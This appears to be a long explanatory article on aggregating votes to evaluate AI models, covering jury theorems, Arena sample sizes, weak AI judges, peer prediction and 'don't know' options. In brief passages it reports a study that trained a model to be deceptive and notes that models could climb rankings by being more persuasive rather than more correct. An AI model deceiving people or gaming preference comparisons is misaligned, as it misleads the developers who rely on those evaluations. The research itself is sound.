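Developers often deal with unreliable voters by collecting more votes. This works well if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on the question and voters make different mistakes. If most voters favor the same wrong answer, extra votes make the group less accurate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and exactly one option is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem has two conditions:

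- Competence. Every voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above 50%.
- Independence. Knowing that one voter is right tells us nothing about whether another is.

If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is:

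Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The table applies this formula to three groups:

| How often each voter is right | 1 voter | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% on every question | 45% | 37% | 16% |
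| 85% on half the questions, 35% on the rest | 60% | 57% | 50% |

The voters in the first and last rows are equally accurate on average. But in the last row, the majority vote of 101 people is almost always right on half the questions and almost always wrong on the other half. A developer who measured only the average would expect 98% accuracy from 101 votes but get 50%, which is worse than asking one person.

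Real groups can show the same effect. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of modern artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge 20 times.

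### Why voters are rarely independent

Voters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. If the wrong response is better laid out, everyone who judges by layout will choose it.

If we look at one pair of responses at a time, its layout and tone are fixed, so voters' mistakes might be independent. But on some pairs, voters will be right less than half the time. They may be right more than half the time on average across all pairs, but then their mistakes are no longer independent. Dietrich (2008) argues that for this kind of reason, Condorcet's two conditions are never justified together.

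A newer theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article allows for misleading questions. It requires questions that voters get right 65% of the time to be at least as common as those they get right 35% of the time, and likewise for 85% and 15% and every other pair equally far from 50%. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but only up to a limit, which is roughly the share of questions on which voters are right more than half the time. For example, suppose voters are right 65% of the time on 70% of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest. A single voter is right 56% of the time overall, and the majority of a very large group is right 70% of the time. The voters in the last row of the table don't meet the condition, because they have no questions at 65% to balance those at 35%.

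Arena users' 74% accuracy on mathematics questions is also an average. A majority of 11 users would be right about 96% of the time if each had a 74% chance of being right on every prompt, but only 74% of the time if they all got the same prompts wrong.

Groups of AI models have the same problem. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) asked five models the same yes-or-no questions 25 times each and found that none of the five ways of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was a good way to pick the right solution from 12 candidates, and attributed this to the models making different mistakes.

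The number of possible answers may help explain the difference. A mathematics problem can have many wrong answers, so mistaken voters may split among them and the right answer can win with less than half the votes. In a discriminating pair, every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong response, so the right one needs more than half.

### How many votes it takes to detect a preference

Even if developers only want to know which model people prefer, a small lead takes many votes to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measures the lead by the preference margin:

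δ = p − 0.5

Here p is the chance that a decisive vote goes to a particular model. If a model wins 55% of decisive votes, its margin is 0.05. The number of decisive votes needed is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%, where power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

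| Split of votes | Margin | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
| 60–40 | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 55–45 | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 51–49 | 0.01 | about 19,600 | about 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

Lee applied this to 34 pairs of models on Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. The median margin was 0.32, which takes 26 votes to detect with 90% power. But six of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and these typically needed about 500 votes. Users also called more ties between the models in these six pairs (21% of votes, compared with 11% across all 34 pairs). If a test finds no clear winner between two models this closely matched, it may have had too few votes.

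Letting voters test the answers doesn't necessarily produce larger margins. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the programs they compare, 27 of 66 pairs of models had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee suggests that voters there also care about things like readability and design, which running the code doesn't settle.

These sample sizes assume independent votes. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, then n votes are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. That number is at most 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.01, a million votes are equivalent to no more than 100 independent ones. Lee found almost no correlation of this kind on Arena, because nearly every vote on a given pair of models concerns a different prompt. But Lee tested for correlation between votes on the same prompt, so the result doesn't rule out a taste that voters share across all prompts, which would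 be part of the measured margin.

More votes help a developer detect which answer voters prefer, but that answer may be wrong. If 60% of voters choose 22.61 euros as the tax on the coat, 263 votes give a developer a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for it.

### Ranking models without knowing the answers

Voters who are often wrong about individual answers can still put models in the right order. Suppose Model A answers a share a of questions correctly and Model B answers a share b. Voters pick the right response in a share q of discriminating pairs, whichever model wrote it, and split evenly on all other pairs. Model A then wins this share of votes:

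0.5 + (q − 0.5) × (a − b)

Suppose Model A answers 70% of questions correctly and Model B 60%, and voters pick the correct answer 60% of the time when only one of the two is correct. Model A then wins 51% of the votes. The more accurate model gets most of the votes whenever voters are right on more than 50% of such pairs, even if they are wrong on many individual questions. But detecting a lead of one percentage point over 50% with 90% power takes about 26,300 votes. If voters were right 74% of the time, about 4,600 votes would be enough to detect Model A's lead.

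In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested how well such rankings work with AI judges. They collected free-form answers from 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks, which had known answers and covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. The judge saw two answers to a question, without being told the correct answer, and chose the one it was more confident was correct. They turned these choices into Bradley–Terry scores and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

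With gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, as the judge, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. This is a strong result, because in almost 60% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong.

The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, asks short factual questions that most of the judges couldn't answer themselves. There, Remeli and Hardt also asked each judge to label single answers as correct or incorrect, and ranked the models by those labels:

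| Judge | Questions the judge could answer | Model pairs in the wrong order, from comparisons | Model pairs in the wrong order, from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 9% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 20% | 38% |
| phi-4 | 5% | 42% | 74% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 10% | 38% | 17% |

A random ranking would put about half of the pairs in the wrong order. Comparisons did better than labels for three of the four weak judges, although phi-4's comparisons were only slightly better than random.

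A judge comparing two answers doesn't need a standard for what counts as correct. If it is too generous, it is generous to both answers, and this cancels out. The error doesn't cancel out when the judge labels each answer separately as correct or incorrect. Gemma called 91% of the attempted answers correct, although even the best models were right only about half the time. Its labels still produced a good ranking, because the few answers it rejected came mostly from the weakest models.

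### When style helps the ranking and when it hurts

The formula for Model A's share of votes assumes an even split when both answers are right or both are wrong. In practice, style decides many of these votes. On Compar:IA, a typical difference in bold text gave the response with more of it about 53% of the votes. Suppose Model B uses more bold text and wins 53% of the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. If the two models' mistakes are independent, these pairs make up 54% of the total, and Model A's overall share falls from 51% to 49.4%. The less accurate model then ranks higher, and collecting more votes would make that result more certain.

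In Remeli and Hardt's experiment, style mostly favoured the more accurate models. Even using only the non-discriminating pairs, they ranked just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. One reason was that weaker models tended to repeat themselves more after giving their final answer.

The researchers tested the effect of repetition on 500 pairs with the judge o3, which initially chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when they added repeated text to the first answer and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. Repetition had no clear effect on discriminating pairs, but o3 was the strongest judge in the study, and a weaker one might rely on repetition there too.

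It is uncertain how much of this applies to people. The AI judges had to say which answer was more likely to be correct, whereas people on voting sites say which is better and may give more weight to style. The experiment also included models of very different ability, and the weakest had an obvious flaw, repetition. The best current models are closer in ability and presumably repeat themselves less, so voters get less help from such cues.

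Remeli and Hardt also didn't test models trained to win comparisons, which could rise in the ranking just by becoming more persuasive.

A good ranking of models also isn't enough for RLHF, because a reward model has to score individual responses. A leaderboard needs only one score per model, so mistakes on different questions can cancel out.

### Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer

If a minority of voters know the right answer, a second question can sometimes reveal it. Prelec and colleagues ask people what they think the answer is and how they think others will answer. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

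Suppose 100 people judge the two answers about the coat. Sixty choose 22.61 euros and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 40 know the tax rule. They choose 19 euros but recognise that the mistake is tempting, so they expect 70% of people to choose 22.61. The average prediction for 22.61 is:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%

Only 60% chose the wrong answer. The right answer, 19 euros, got 40% of the votes, more than the 24% people expected, so it is the surprisingly popular one.

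The method depends on informed voters expecting others to be wrong. If the 40 people who know the rule think it is common knowledge and expect only 20% to choose 22.61, the average prediction for that answer falls to 56%. Since 60% chose it, the wrong answer is then more popular than predicted, and the method selects it. In this example, the method works only if the informed voters expect more than 30% of people to make the mistake.

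Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the best answer the evidence supports in an idealised model with the following assumptions:

- The group is very large.
- People share the same background knowledge and know how votes would split if each answer were the correct one.
- Each person has some private evidence, and these pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know which answer is correct.
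- People reason correctly from their evidence to their vote and their prediction.

They also show that no method based only on votes and confidence can do this reliably, because the same votes and confidence levels can occur whichever answer is correct.

In experiments with 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It worked best on US state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg tend to expect that mistake. On general knowledge questions, the reduction was only 14%. People mostly predicted that others' answers would be fairly evenly split on these questions, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

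*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to pairwise comparisons. The researchers asked 720 online workers about sets of four countries, films or paintings, for example which country had the largest population. The workers also predicted which answers would be most common, but did not have to estimate percentages. Applied to each pair of options, the method beat standard voting rules, even when the votes alone and the predictions alone were no better than guessing. But the researchers needed the correct answers to 15 of the 60 questions to tune the method.

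Voters comparing AI answers may find it harder to predict other people's choices. They would have to guess how many people a misleading explanation will convince, which may be difficult if it convinces them too. The method also needs many people to judge the same pair. Hosseini and colleagues collected 20 responses per question in each format, while Wang and colleagues collected only three to five judgements on each pair of AI responses.

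The method doesn't seem to help when the voters are AI models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four AI models judged 871 code review items, and the surprisingly popular answer was right slightly less often than the majority answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that on a set of difficult exam questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. They argue that groups of AI models rarely contain an informed minority that expects the majority to be wrong.

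### Peer prediction

Peer prediction gives voters a reason to report honestly when nobody can check their answers. It rewards a voter whose answer helps to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, describe a version with three roles. An "expert" estimates how likely one participant, the target, is to give a particular answer. The expert then sees the answer of another participant, the source, and updates the estimate. The source's reward is:

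log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The reward is positive if the source's answer made the target's actual answer seem more likely. The expert needs to give honest probabilities but doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

Suppose two people judge the same discriminating pair. Each is right 70% of the time, independently, and either response is equally likely to be the right one. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time. Before seeing the source's vote, the expert gives each response a 50% chance of getting the target's vote. Afterwards, the expert gives the source's choice 58%. If the target votes honestly, the source's average reward is:

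- 0.013 for an honest vote
- −0.013 for a random vote
- −0.039 for deliberately voting for the response that seems worse

The theory shows that no one can gain by voting dishonestly, provided everyone else votes honestly, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives people a higher reward. Both results assume that, before seeing their own evidence, everyone has the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest voting is still approximately stable when these beliefs differ, as long as there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same varied population.

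Surface cues can undermine this scoring. Suppose everyone votes for the longer response, and the expert can't anticipate this because they don't see the responses. One person's vote then predicts another's perfectly, and the average reward is 0.69, more than 50 times the reward for honest judgement. An expert who could see the lengths and knew about the habit would predict the votes, and the reward would fall to zero. The scoring therefore has to account for every cue that voters might share.

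Other versions are designed specifically for comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes one that relies on people's comparisons being consistent, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as either of those. But even a perfect payment scheme only gets people to report what they believe, so someone who believes that the tax is 22.61 euros will still choose the wrong response.

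To test their method, Qiu and colleagues trained a model to be deceptive, then used peer prediction rewards to recover most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert was a very small model.

The evidence from people is less encouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an early experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. They reported the truth less often than people who had no financial reason to be honest, because the rewards encouraged them to coordinate on untruthful answers. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the experiment didn't test whether these payments would get voters to do more work, such as looking up the tax rule before they vote.

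## Is it better to force a choice or to allow "don't know"?

A voter who has never thought about value added tax may not believe either answer about the coat. The developer can make that person choose anyway or offer a "don't know" button.

The main argument for forcing a choice is that people who feel unsure often know something. A voter may suspect that 22.61 euros is too much tax without being able to say why. If such hunches are right 60% of the time, a thousand of them contain useful information, which is lost when voters choose "don't know". The option also lets tired or bored voters skip comparisons they could have worked out.

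The argument for allowing "don't know" is that some votes are worse than no vote. A random guess adds noise, and a choice based on a misleading surface cue adds systematic error. If people answer "don't know" in those cases, the remaining votes are more accurate, and the developer can see which comparisons may need an expert.

Much of the disagreement is about how often people who answer "don't know" would have been right if forced to choose.

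### A worked comparison

Suppose a voter judges discriminating pairs and knows the right response in 40% of them. In the other 60%, the voter follows a surface cue, such as a confident tone, which points to the right response with probability c. If the voter must choose every time, the voter's accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6c.

Now suppose the voter can answer "don't know". Out of 100 pairs, they do so on 36 of the 60 where they don't know the answer (60%) and, out of excessive caution, on 4 of the 40 where they do (10%). That makes 40 abstentions, so coverage is 60%.

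A fair evaluation of forced choice against allowing "don't know" must consider both how accurate the votes are and how many there are. One way is to score a right vote +1, a wrong vote −1 and an abstention 0, then divide the mean score by the standard deviation of the scores. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given level of certainty is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so doubling the ratio cuts the number needed to a quarter.

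Score a right vote as +1, a wrong vote as −1 and an abstention as 0. At c = 0.5, a forced choice gives 70 right votes and 30 wrong ones, so the mean score is 0.40, the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.92, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.44. With a "don't know" button, there are 48 right votes, 12 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. The mean falls to 0.36, but the standard deviation falls proportionally more, to √(0.60 − 0.36²) = 0.69, so the ratio rises to 0.52.

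| How often the cue is right (c) | Forced choice: right and wrong votes | Ratio | With "don't know": right and wrong votes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58 and 42 | 0.16 | 43 and 17 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 70 and 30 | 0.44 | 48 and 12 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 82 and 18 | 0.83 | 53 and 7 | 0.73 |

The "don't know" button is better than a forced choice in the first two rows and worse in the third. The result depends on how many of the 36 guesses it removes would have been right. At c = 0.3, about 25 would have been wrong and 11 right, so the developer is better off without them. At c = 0.5, they would have split evenly and added only noise. At c = 0.7, about 25 would have been right and 11 wrong, so losing them harms the developer more than the reduction in noise helps. With these rates of abstention, the two designs are equally good when the cue is right about 61% of the time.

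The "don't know" button raises the accuracy of the decisive votes in every row, from 58% to 72%, from 70% to 80% and from 82% to 88%. A developer who looked only at that accuracy would miss the button's effect on the number of comparisons needed to reach the same certainty. The button cuts that number to a fifth in the first row but increases it by about 30% in the last.

The result in the last row might not change even if voters were better at recognizing what they don't know. A voter who abstained on exactly the pairs they didn't know would have a ratio of 0.82, slightly below the 0.83 from a forced choice, because guesses that are right 70% of the time add useful information.

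A "don't know" button can also change which response wins. In the earlier example of 100 people voting on the coat, 40 knew the tax rule and the other 60 took 19% of the label price, so the wrong response won by 60 to 40. If 60% of the mistaken voters and 10% of the informed ones abstained, the right response would win by 36 to 24. But mistaken voters would abstain only if they had doubts, and many may have none. If fewer than 40% of the mistaken voters abstained, and still 10% of the informed ones, the wrong response would win.

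The assumed abstention rates are probably optimistic. Workers who sorted consumer complaints into categories abstained on about 17% of the hardest complaints and 3% of the easiest. With those rates, the three ratios would be 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. These are all close to the forced-choice figures, so allowing "don't know" makes little difference when people rarely choose it.

Voters could also cancel the benefit by pressing "don't know" out of laziness. At c = 0.5, a forced choice becomes better once voters press the button on more than about 27% of the comparisons where they know the answer. At c = 0.3, that threshold is nearly half.

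### Why perception researchers can correct for guessing

Scientists who study perception often use forced choices, and their reasoning helps show when forcing works. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard argument for experiments in which people pick the better of two distorted versions of an image. If half of the people can see the difference and the other half have to guess, half of the guesses will be right, so 75% of all the choices will be correct.

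Researchers can run this backwards. If p is the share of correct choices and d is the share of people who detect the difference, then:

d = 2p − 1

A result of 75% therefore means that half of the people saw the difference. Nobody had to say whether they were guessing.

Forcing a choice avoids a problem with "don't know" answers, which is that people differ in how sure they need to be before they answer. Suppose two people can each see the difference between the images in half of the pairs. The bold one guesses on the rest and is right 75% of the time. The cautious one abstains on every pair where they see no difference and on a fifth of those where they do, so they name the right image in only 40% of the pairs. The cautious person looks worse, although their eyesight is equally good. With a forced choice, both score 75%.

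The correction for guessing works only if people who can't see the difference pick each option equally often. That is a reasonable assumption for two nearly identical photographs, but people who can't tell which AI answer is right often follow surface cues. If d is the share of people who can tell, and c is the share of the rest who pick the correct answer anyway, the share of correct votes is d + (1 − d)c. The developer knows only that total, which isn't enough to work out both d and c. So the 74% accuracy on Arena's mathematics questions isn't enough to work out how many users knew the answer.

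A "don't know" button could help, because the developer would also see how many voters say they don't know. But that number depends on how cautious the voters are, so it doesn't measure ignorance directly.

### What survey researchers found

Survey researchers also have to decide whether to offer a "no opinion" option when they ask about a policy that many people have never considered. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) examined this choice in nine experiments across three household surveys. Many experienced researchers believed that the option relieves people of the pressure to make something up. The rival theory was that people satisfice, which means they think just enough to give an acceptable answer, so if "no opinion" is acceptable, they can avoid thinking altogether.

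The results supported the second theory. Offering a "don't know" option reduced the number of opinions collected without improving their quality, and people with the least education were the most likely to choose it. Many survey organisations still follow the resulting advice to leave the option out.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, argue that this advice is worth reconsidering now that most surveys are online. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and randomly chose who would see a "don't know" option. The researchers told everyone in advance that they could also skip questions.

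People offered a "don't know" option chose it or skipped the question 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%), while people without the option skipped only 10 times out of 19,240. The share who said "don't know" was highest for the two tax questions (38.5% for the estate tax and 20% for capital gains tax) and ranged from about 6% to 13% for the rest. It was roughly twice as high among people who knew little about politics as among those who knew a lot.

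One participant saw the estate tax question twice, first with a "don't know" option and then without it. They wrote to the researchers that they still had no idea, and that their second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

Both theories predict that people will choose "don't know" more often on hard questions, so Elkjær and Wlezien also looked at confidence. People who answered when they could have chosen "don't know" were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. The researchers take this as evidence that the option removes answers from people with no real opinion. The result fits that explanation well but doesn't rule out the other, because people who could form an opinion with a minute's thought but don't bother would presumably also feel unsure of a hurried answer.

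The effect on overall public opinion was small. If people without an opinion guess at random, forcing them to answer should pull the results towards an even split. The average shift in that direction was about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. But the effects were larger among people who knew little about politics. They split almost evenly on the estate tax when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax.

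On three of the eight questions, even the less informed group showed no such shift. People without an opinion may have answered those questions using a rule of thumb instead of guessing, much as voters rely on surface cues. Judging by the averages across all eight questions, people who would have said "don't know" took the more popular side roughly 60% of the time when they had to choose, compared with nearly 70% for everyone else. Their forced answers may therefore not have been entirely random, though the margin of error is wide.

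Opinions about taxes can't be marked right or wrong, so neither study shows whether a "don't know" option makes answers more accurate. The finding that applies most directly is that almost nobody in the survey used the permission to skip. LMArena gives voters similar permission by advising them that they don't need to vote when unsure. Its voters may skip more often, because they can close the page, whereas the survey participants belonged to an online panel. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that the people who vote had an opinion just because they were free not to.

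### Paying people to skip

Ordinary crowdsourcing pay rewards guessing. If people are paid for each correct answer and lose nothing for a wrong one, guessing between two responses earns half the full rate on average, while "don't know" earns nothing. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip a question when unsure.

The developer hides a few questions with gold labels among the others and chooses a threshold T, the confidence above which people should answer. Everyone starts with a small bonus. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, skipping a gold question leaves it unchanged, and answering one wrong reduces it to zero.

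With three gold questions, a threshold T of 50% and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents. It doubles with each correct answer, stays the same when a question is skipped, and drops to zero after a wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability p therefore multiplies their expected bonus by p/T by answering, which increases it only if p is above T.

For pairwise comparisons, a voter would never gain by skipping if the threshold were 50%, because the voter always gives the response that seems more likely to be right at least a 50% chance. The developer needs a higher threshold, such as the 75% that Shah and Zhou used in their simulations. The bonus would then start at about 34 cents and rise to 45, 60 and 80 cents. A voter who was 60% sure of each of the three gold comparisons would expect about 17 cents from answering them all and 34 cents from skipping them all.

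Shah and Zhou prove that their seemingly harsh rule, under which people lose everything after one mistake, is the only one that meets two requirements. The rule has to make skipping the best choice exactly when a person's confidence is below the threshold, and it has to pay only the minimum to people who get every attempted gold question wrong.

It also pays little to people who click at random. In the 80-cent example, they would earn 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds up rewards for each question.

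People who skip everything are harder to deal with. With a 75% threshold, they would earn 34 cents for no work. Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule can fully prevent this. If skipping everything earned only the minimum, people who were unsure of every answer would have nothing to lose by guessing. A higher threshold removes more guesses but also increases the reward for doing nothing.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They had 35 people do each of nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech, under each of three designs. In the first, people could not skip questions and earned a fixed amount per correct answer. In the second, they could choose "I'm not sure" and were paid under the new rule. The third also asked them how sure they were of each answer.

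In Shah and Zhou's experiments, people who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower. Accuracy on answered questions can rise while useful information is lost, as the worked comparison shows. But majority votes of 3 to 11 people on the five multiple-choice tasks also had fewer errors in most cases when people could skip, and often fewer than half as many.

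This is the best evidence here that skipping can improve the final result, but the experiment changed the payment rule as well as adding the option to skip. The new rule gave people who could skip a strong reason not to guess, while the others had a reason to guess at everything. It's unclear how much a "don't know" button would achieve without the new rule. Shah and Zhou also call the experiments preliminary, because participants worked under the rule only briefly and for small sums.

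The rule doesn't help with overconfident voters. Clara, from the earlier example, was 85% sure of choices that were right only half the time, so she would still vote on all of those questions under a 75% threshold. The rule would reduce her pay but leave her wrong votes in the data.

The experiment that asked about confidence suggests a compromise. People chose an answer and marked how sure they were, with labels such as "moderately sure" or "absolutely sure", and the answers they were surer of were more often correct. A developer who collects both the choice and the confidence can keep uncertain choices without treating them as knowledge. People in this experiment could still skip, but a developer could also ask for confidence after a forced choice. Meta did something similar when it let annotators call a response "negligibly better/unsure".

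### What makes people use the option

Krosnick and colleagues found that people were more drawn to "no opinion" when they answered secretly. They may have been less ashamed to admit ignorance, or less worried that someone would notice they weren't trying. Nobody is watching on a voting site either, so depending on which explanation is right, voters there will use a "don't know" button to admit ignorance honestly or to save effort.

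Paid annotators are in a different position because their employer can see how often they abstain. An annotator who thinks "don't know" looks like poor work will probably guess, whatever the instructions say. But if every choice requires a written explanation and "don't know" doesn't, annotators may abstain because it's the quickest way to finish.

In surveys, some people who have no opinion choose a neutral middle answer because it is less embarrassing than admitting ignorance. The tie button on a voting site can serve the same purpose, so some voters with no opinion might still choose it even if the site added a "don't know" button.

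People also choose "don't know" for reasons unrelated to a lack of knowledge. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* reports several, compiled by the survey researchers Krosnick and Fabrigar. People may be torn between two views or be neutral, and find no suitable option. They may not understand the question or the scale, or they may want to save effort. A voter who sees that both responses give 19 euros might press "don't know" if there is no tie button. To find out how many people can't tell which response is right, a developer needs both a tie button and a "don't know" button, and has to explain the difference.

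The wording of the question probably also matters. A voter asked "which is better?" can honestly prefer the friendlier answer without knowing whether it gets the tax right, so they have no reason to abstain. If the same person were asked "which answer is correct?", not knowing would be a reason to choose "don't know".

### When people are torn between two values

People can also be unable to choose because two things they care about conflict. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, one participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and one who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said they "wouldn't sleep well" after deciding. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 transcripts of such interviews.

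Flanigan and Si then simulated a program learning from people like this. Each simulated person gave different weights to five features of the candidates, such as age. The person was undecided when there were strong reasons to favor each candidate, or when the candidates hardly differed on anything the person cared about. The program asked each person to compare a series of pairs of candidates and tried to work out the weights.

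In the first simulations, the person had to choose every time, and the program interpreted the choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Flanigan and Si tried different ways in which an undecided person might choose, then measured how much worse the program's decisions were than the best ones available:

| How the undecided person chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
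| Followed the most important feature that favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are percentages of the gap between the best and worst possible choices. They were small on average, even though the program had misjudged the weights considerably, but large in the worst case. The bias towards similar candidates caused the largest average and worst-case losses, because it pushed the program consistently in the wrong direction. A cue that attracts unsure voters to wrong answers could have the same effect.

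The next simulations compared three ways of handling indecision:

- Force a choice. The person always chose, and the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is the best case for this design.
- Discard indecision. The person could report being undecided, and the program ignored those comparisons.
- Use indecision. The program treated "undecided" as information about the person's weights.

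With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 comparisons was 0.16 with forced choices, 0.34 when indecision was discarded and 0.014 when it was used (the maximum error is 2). The program that used indecision got the error below 0.05 after about 25 comparisons. Letting people also say whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference.

Discarding undecided answers did worse than forcing a choice because it removed the comparisons where the person's values were most evenly balanced, rather than a random sample. Using the undecided answers worked well for the same reason. "Undecided" meant that the considerations on each side were nearly equal, or that neither mattered much, which narrows down the possible weights. Forcing a choice did best only when people were undecided about almost everything, and that result assumed that undecided people choose exactly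 as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

Most of this benefit probably disappears when people lack knowledge. Being torn between two kidney patients shows something about how a person's values compare, but not knowing whether the tax is 19 euros or 22.61 shows nothing about which answer is correct. A program that treated a voter's "don't know" about the tax as a near tie would wrongly learn that the two answers are almost equally good.

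Flanigan and Si note that their simulated people reported indecision accurately apart from some random noise, and that real people might overuse the indecision option to save effort. The program also chose the most informative question each time. With randomly chosen questions, the gains from using indecision might be smaller.

### Testing the two designs on AI answers

None of these experiments compared forcing a choice with allowing "don't know" on pairs of AI answers with gold labels. A pilot in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a voter who can't check. Ten people compared two possible next steps for a machine learning project, one recommended by the project's own researchers and the other taken from a similar paper. Participants could abstain if they lacked the expertise, found the options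 unclear or needed more context.

Participants abstained in 13 of 108 cases, or 12%. When they chose, they picked the authors' recommendation 61% of the time. With so few abstentions, forcing a choice could only have moved this figure to between 54% (if all 13 had picked the other step) and 66% (if all 13 had picked the authors'). The authors' recommendation isn't a definitive correct answer, since the alternative may have been just as good. Participants could also decide how many pairs to judge, so some may have avoided hard ones without recording an abstention.

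Trehan and Chopra asked people why they abstained, and most voting sites could do the same. Only some of the reasons people could give were about their own knowledge. Others, such as an unclear option or missing context, were problems with the comparison that the developer can fix.

To compare the designs properly, a developer could randomly assign voters to a forced choice or a "don't know" button, give both groups the same discriminating pairs, and count the right votes, wrong votes and abstentions. The developer could also ask everyone who abstains for their best guess. The share of correct guesses would show whether the button removes useful hunches or harmful mistakes.

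Such a test doesn't have to be large. If people who abstain are right 70% of the time when they guess, about 49 guesses give an 80% chance of showing that they do better than a coin toss. At the pilot's 12% abstention rate, collecting that many guesses would take roughly 400 comparisons. If they are right only 60% of the time, the test would need about 1,600 comparisons. The guesses should also cover many questions, because people who abstain on the same pair may all be drawn to the same response.

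## How should ties and "don't know" answers be used in training?

Many voters don't name a winner, even on sites without a "don't know" button. In the arena-style votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", which together make up more than a third. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts only wins and losses, so developers must either discard these votes, count each one as half a win for each side, or use a formula that also predicts ties.

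All three options were designed for voters who think the responses are equally good. They can go wrong when a voter doesn't know which response is right.

### Discarding ties or splitting them

Discarding ties is the simplest option, and Meta did this for Llama 3 with pairs that annotators found similar. It can waste a lot of data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) started with 3,600 comparisons of answers to legal questions and kept only 1,220 after discarding ties. (A fixed set of rules decided which pairs were ties, not human voters.)

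If the developer counts a tie as half a win each way, the training penalty for that pair is:

−½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A)

Counting a tie as half a win for each response pulls their scores together, because the training loss is smallest when the scores are equal. That makes sense when both responses put the tax on the coat at 19 euros. *EditReward* (2025), which scores edited images, uses a variant when one image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. It turns each of these ties into two training examples with opposite winners. In a model with a single score per image, this has the same effect as counting half a win for each image, but with twice the weight.

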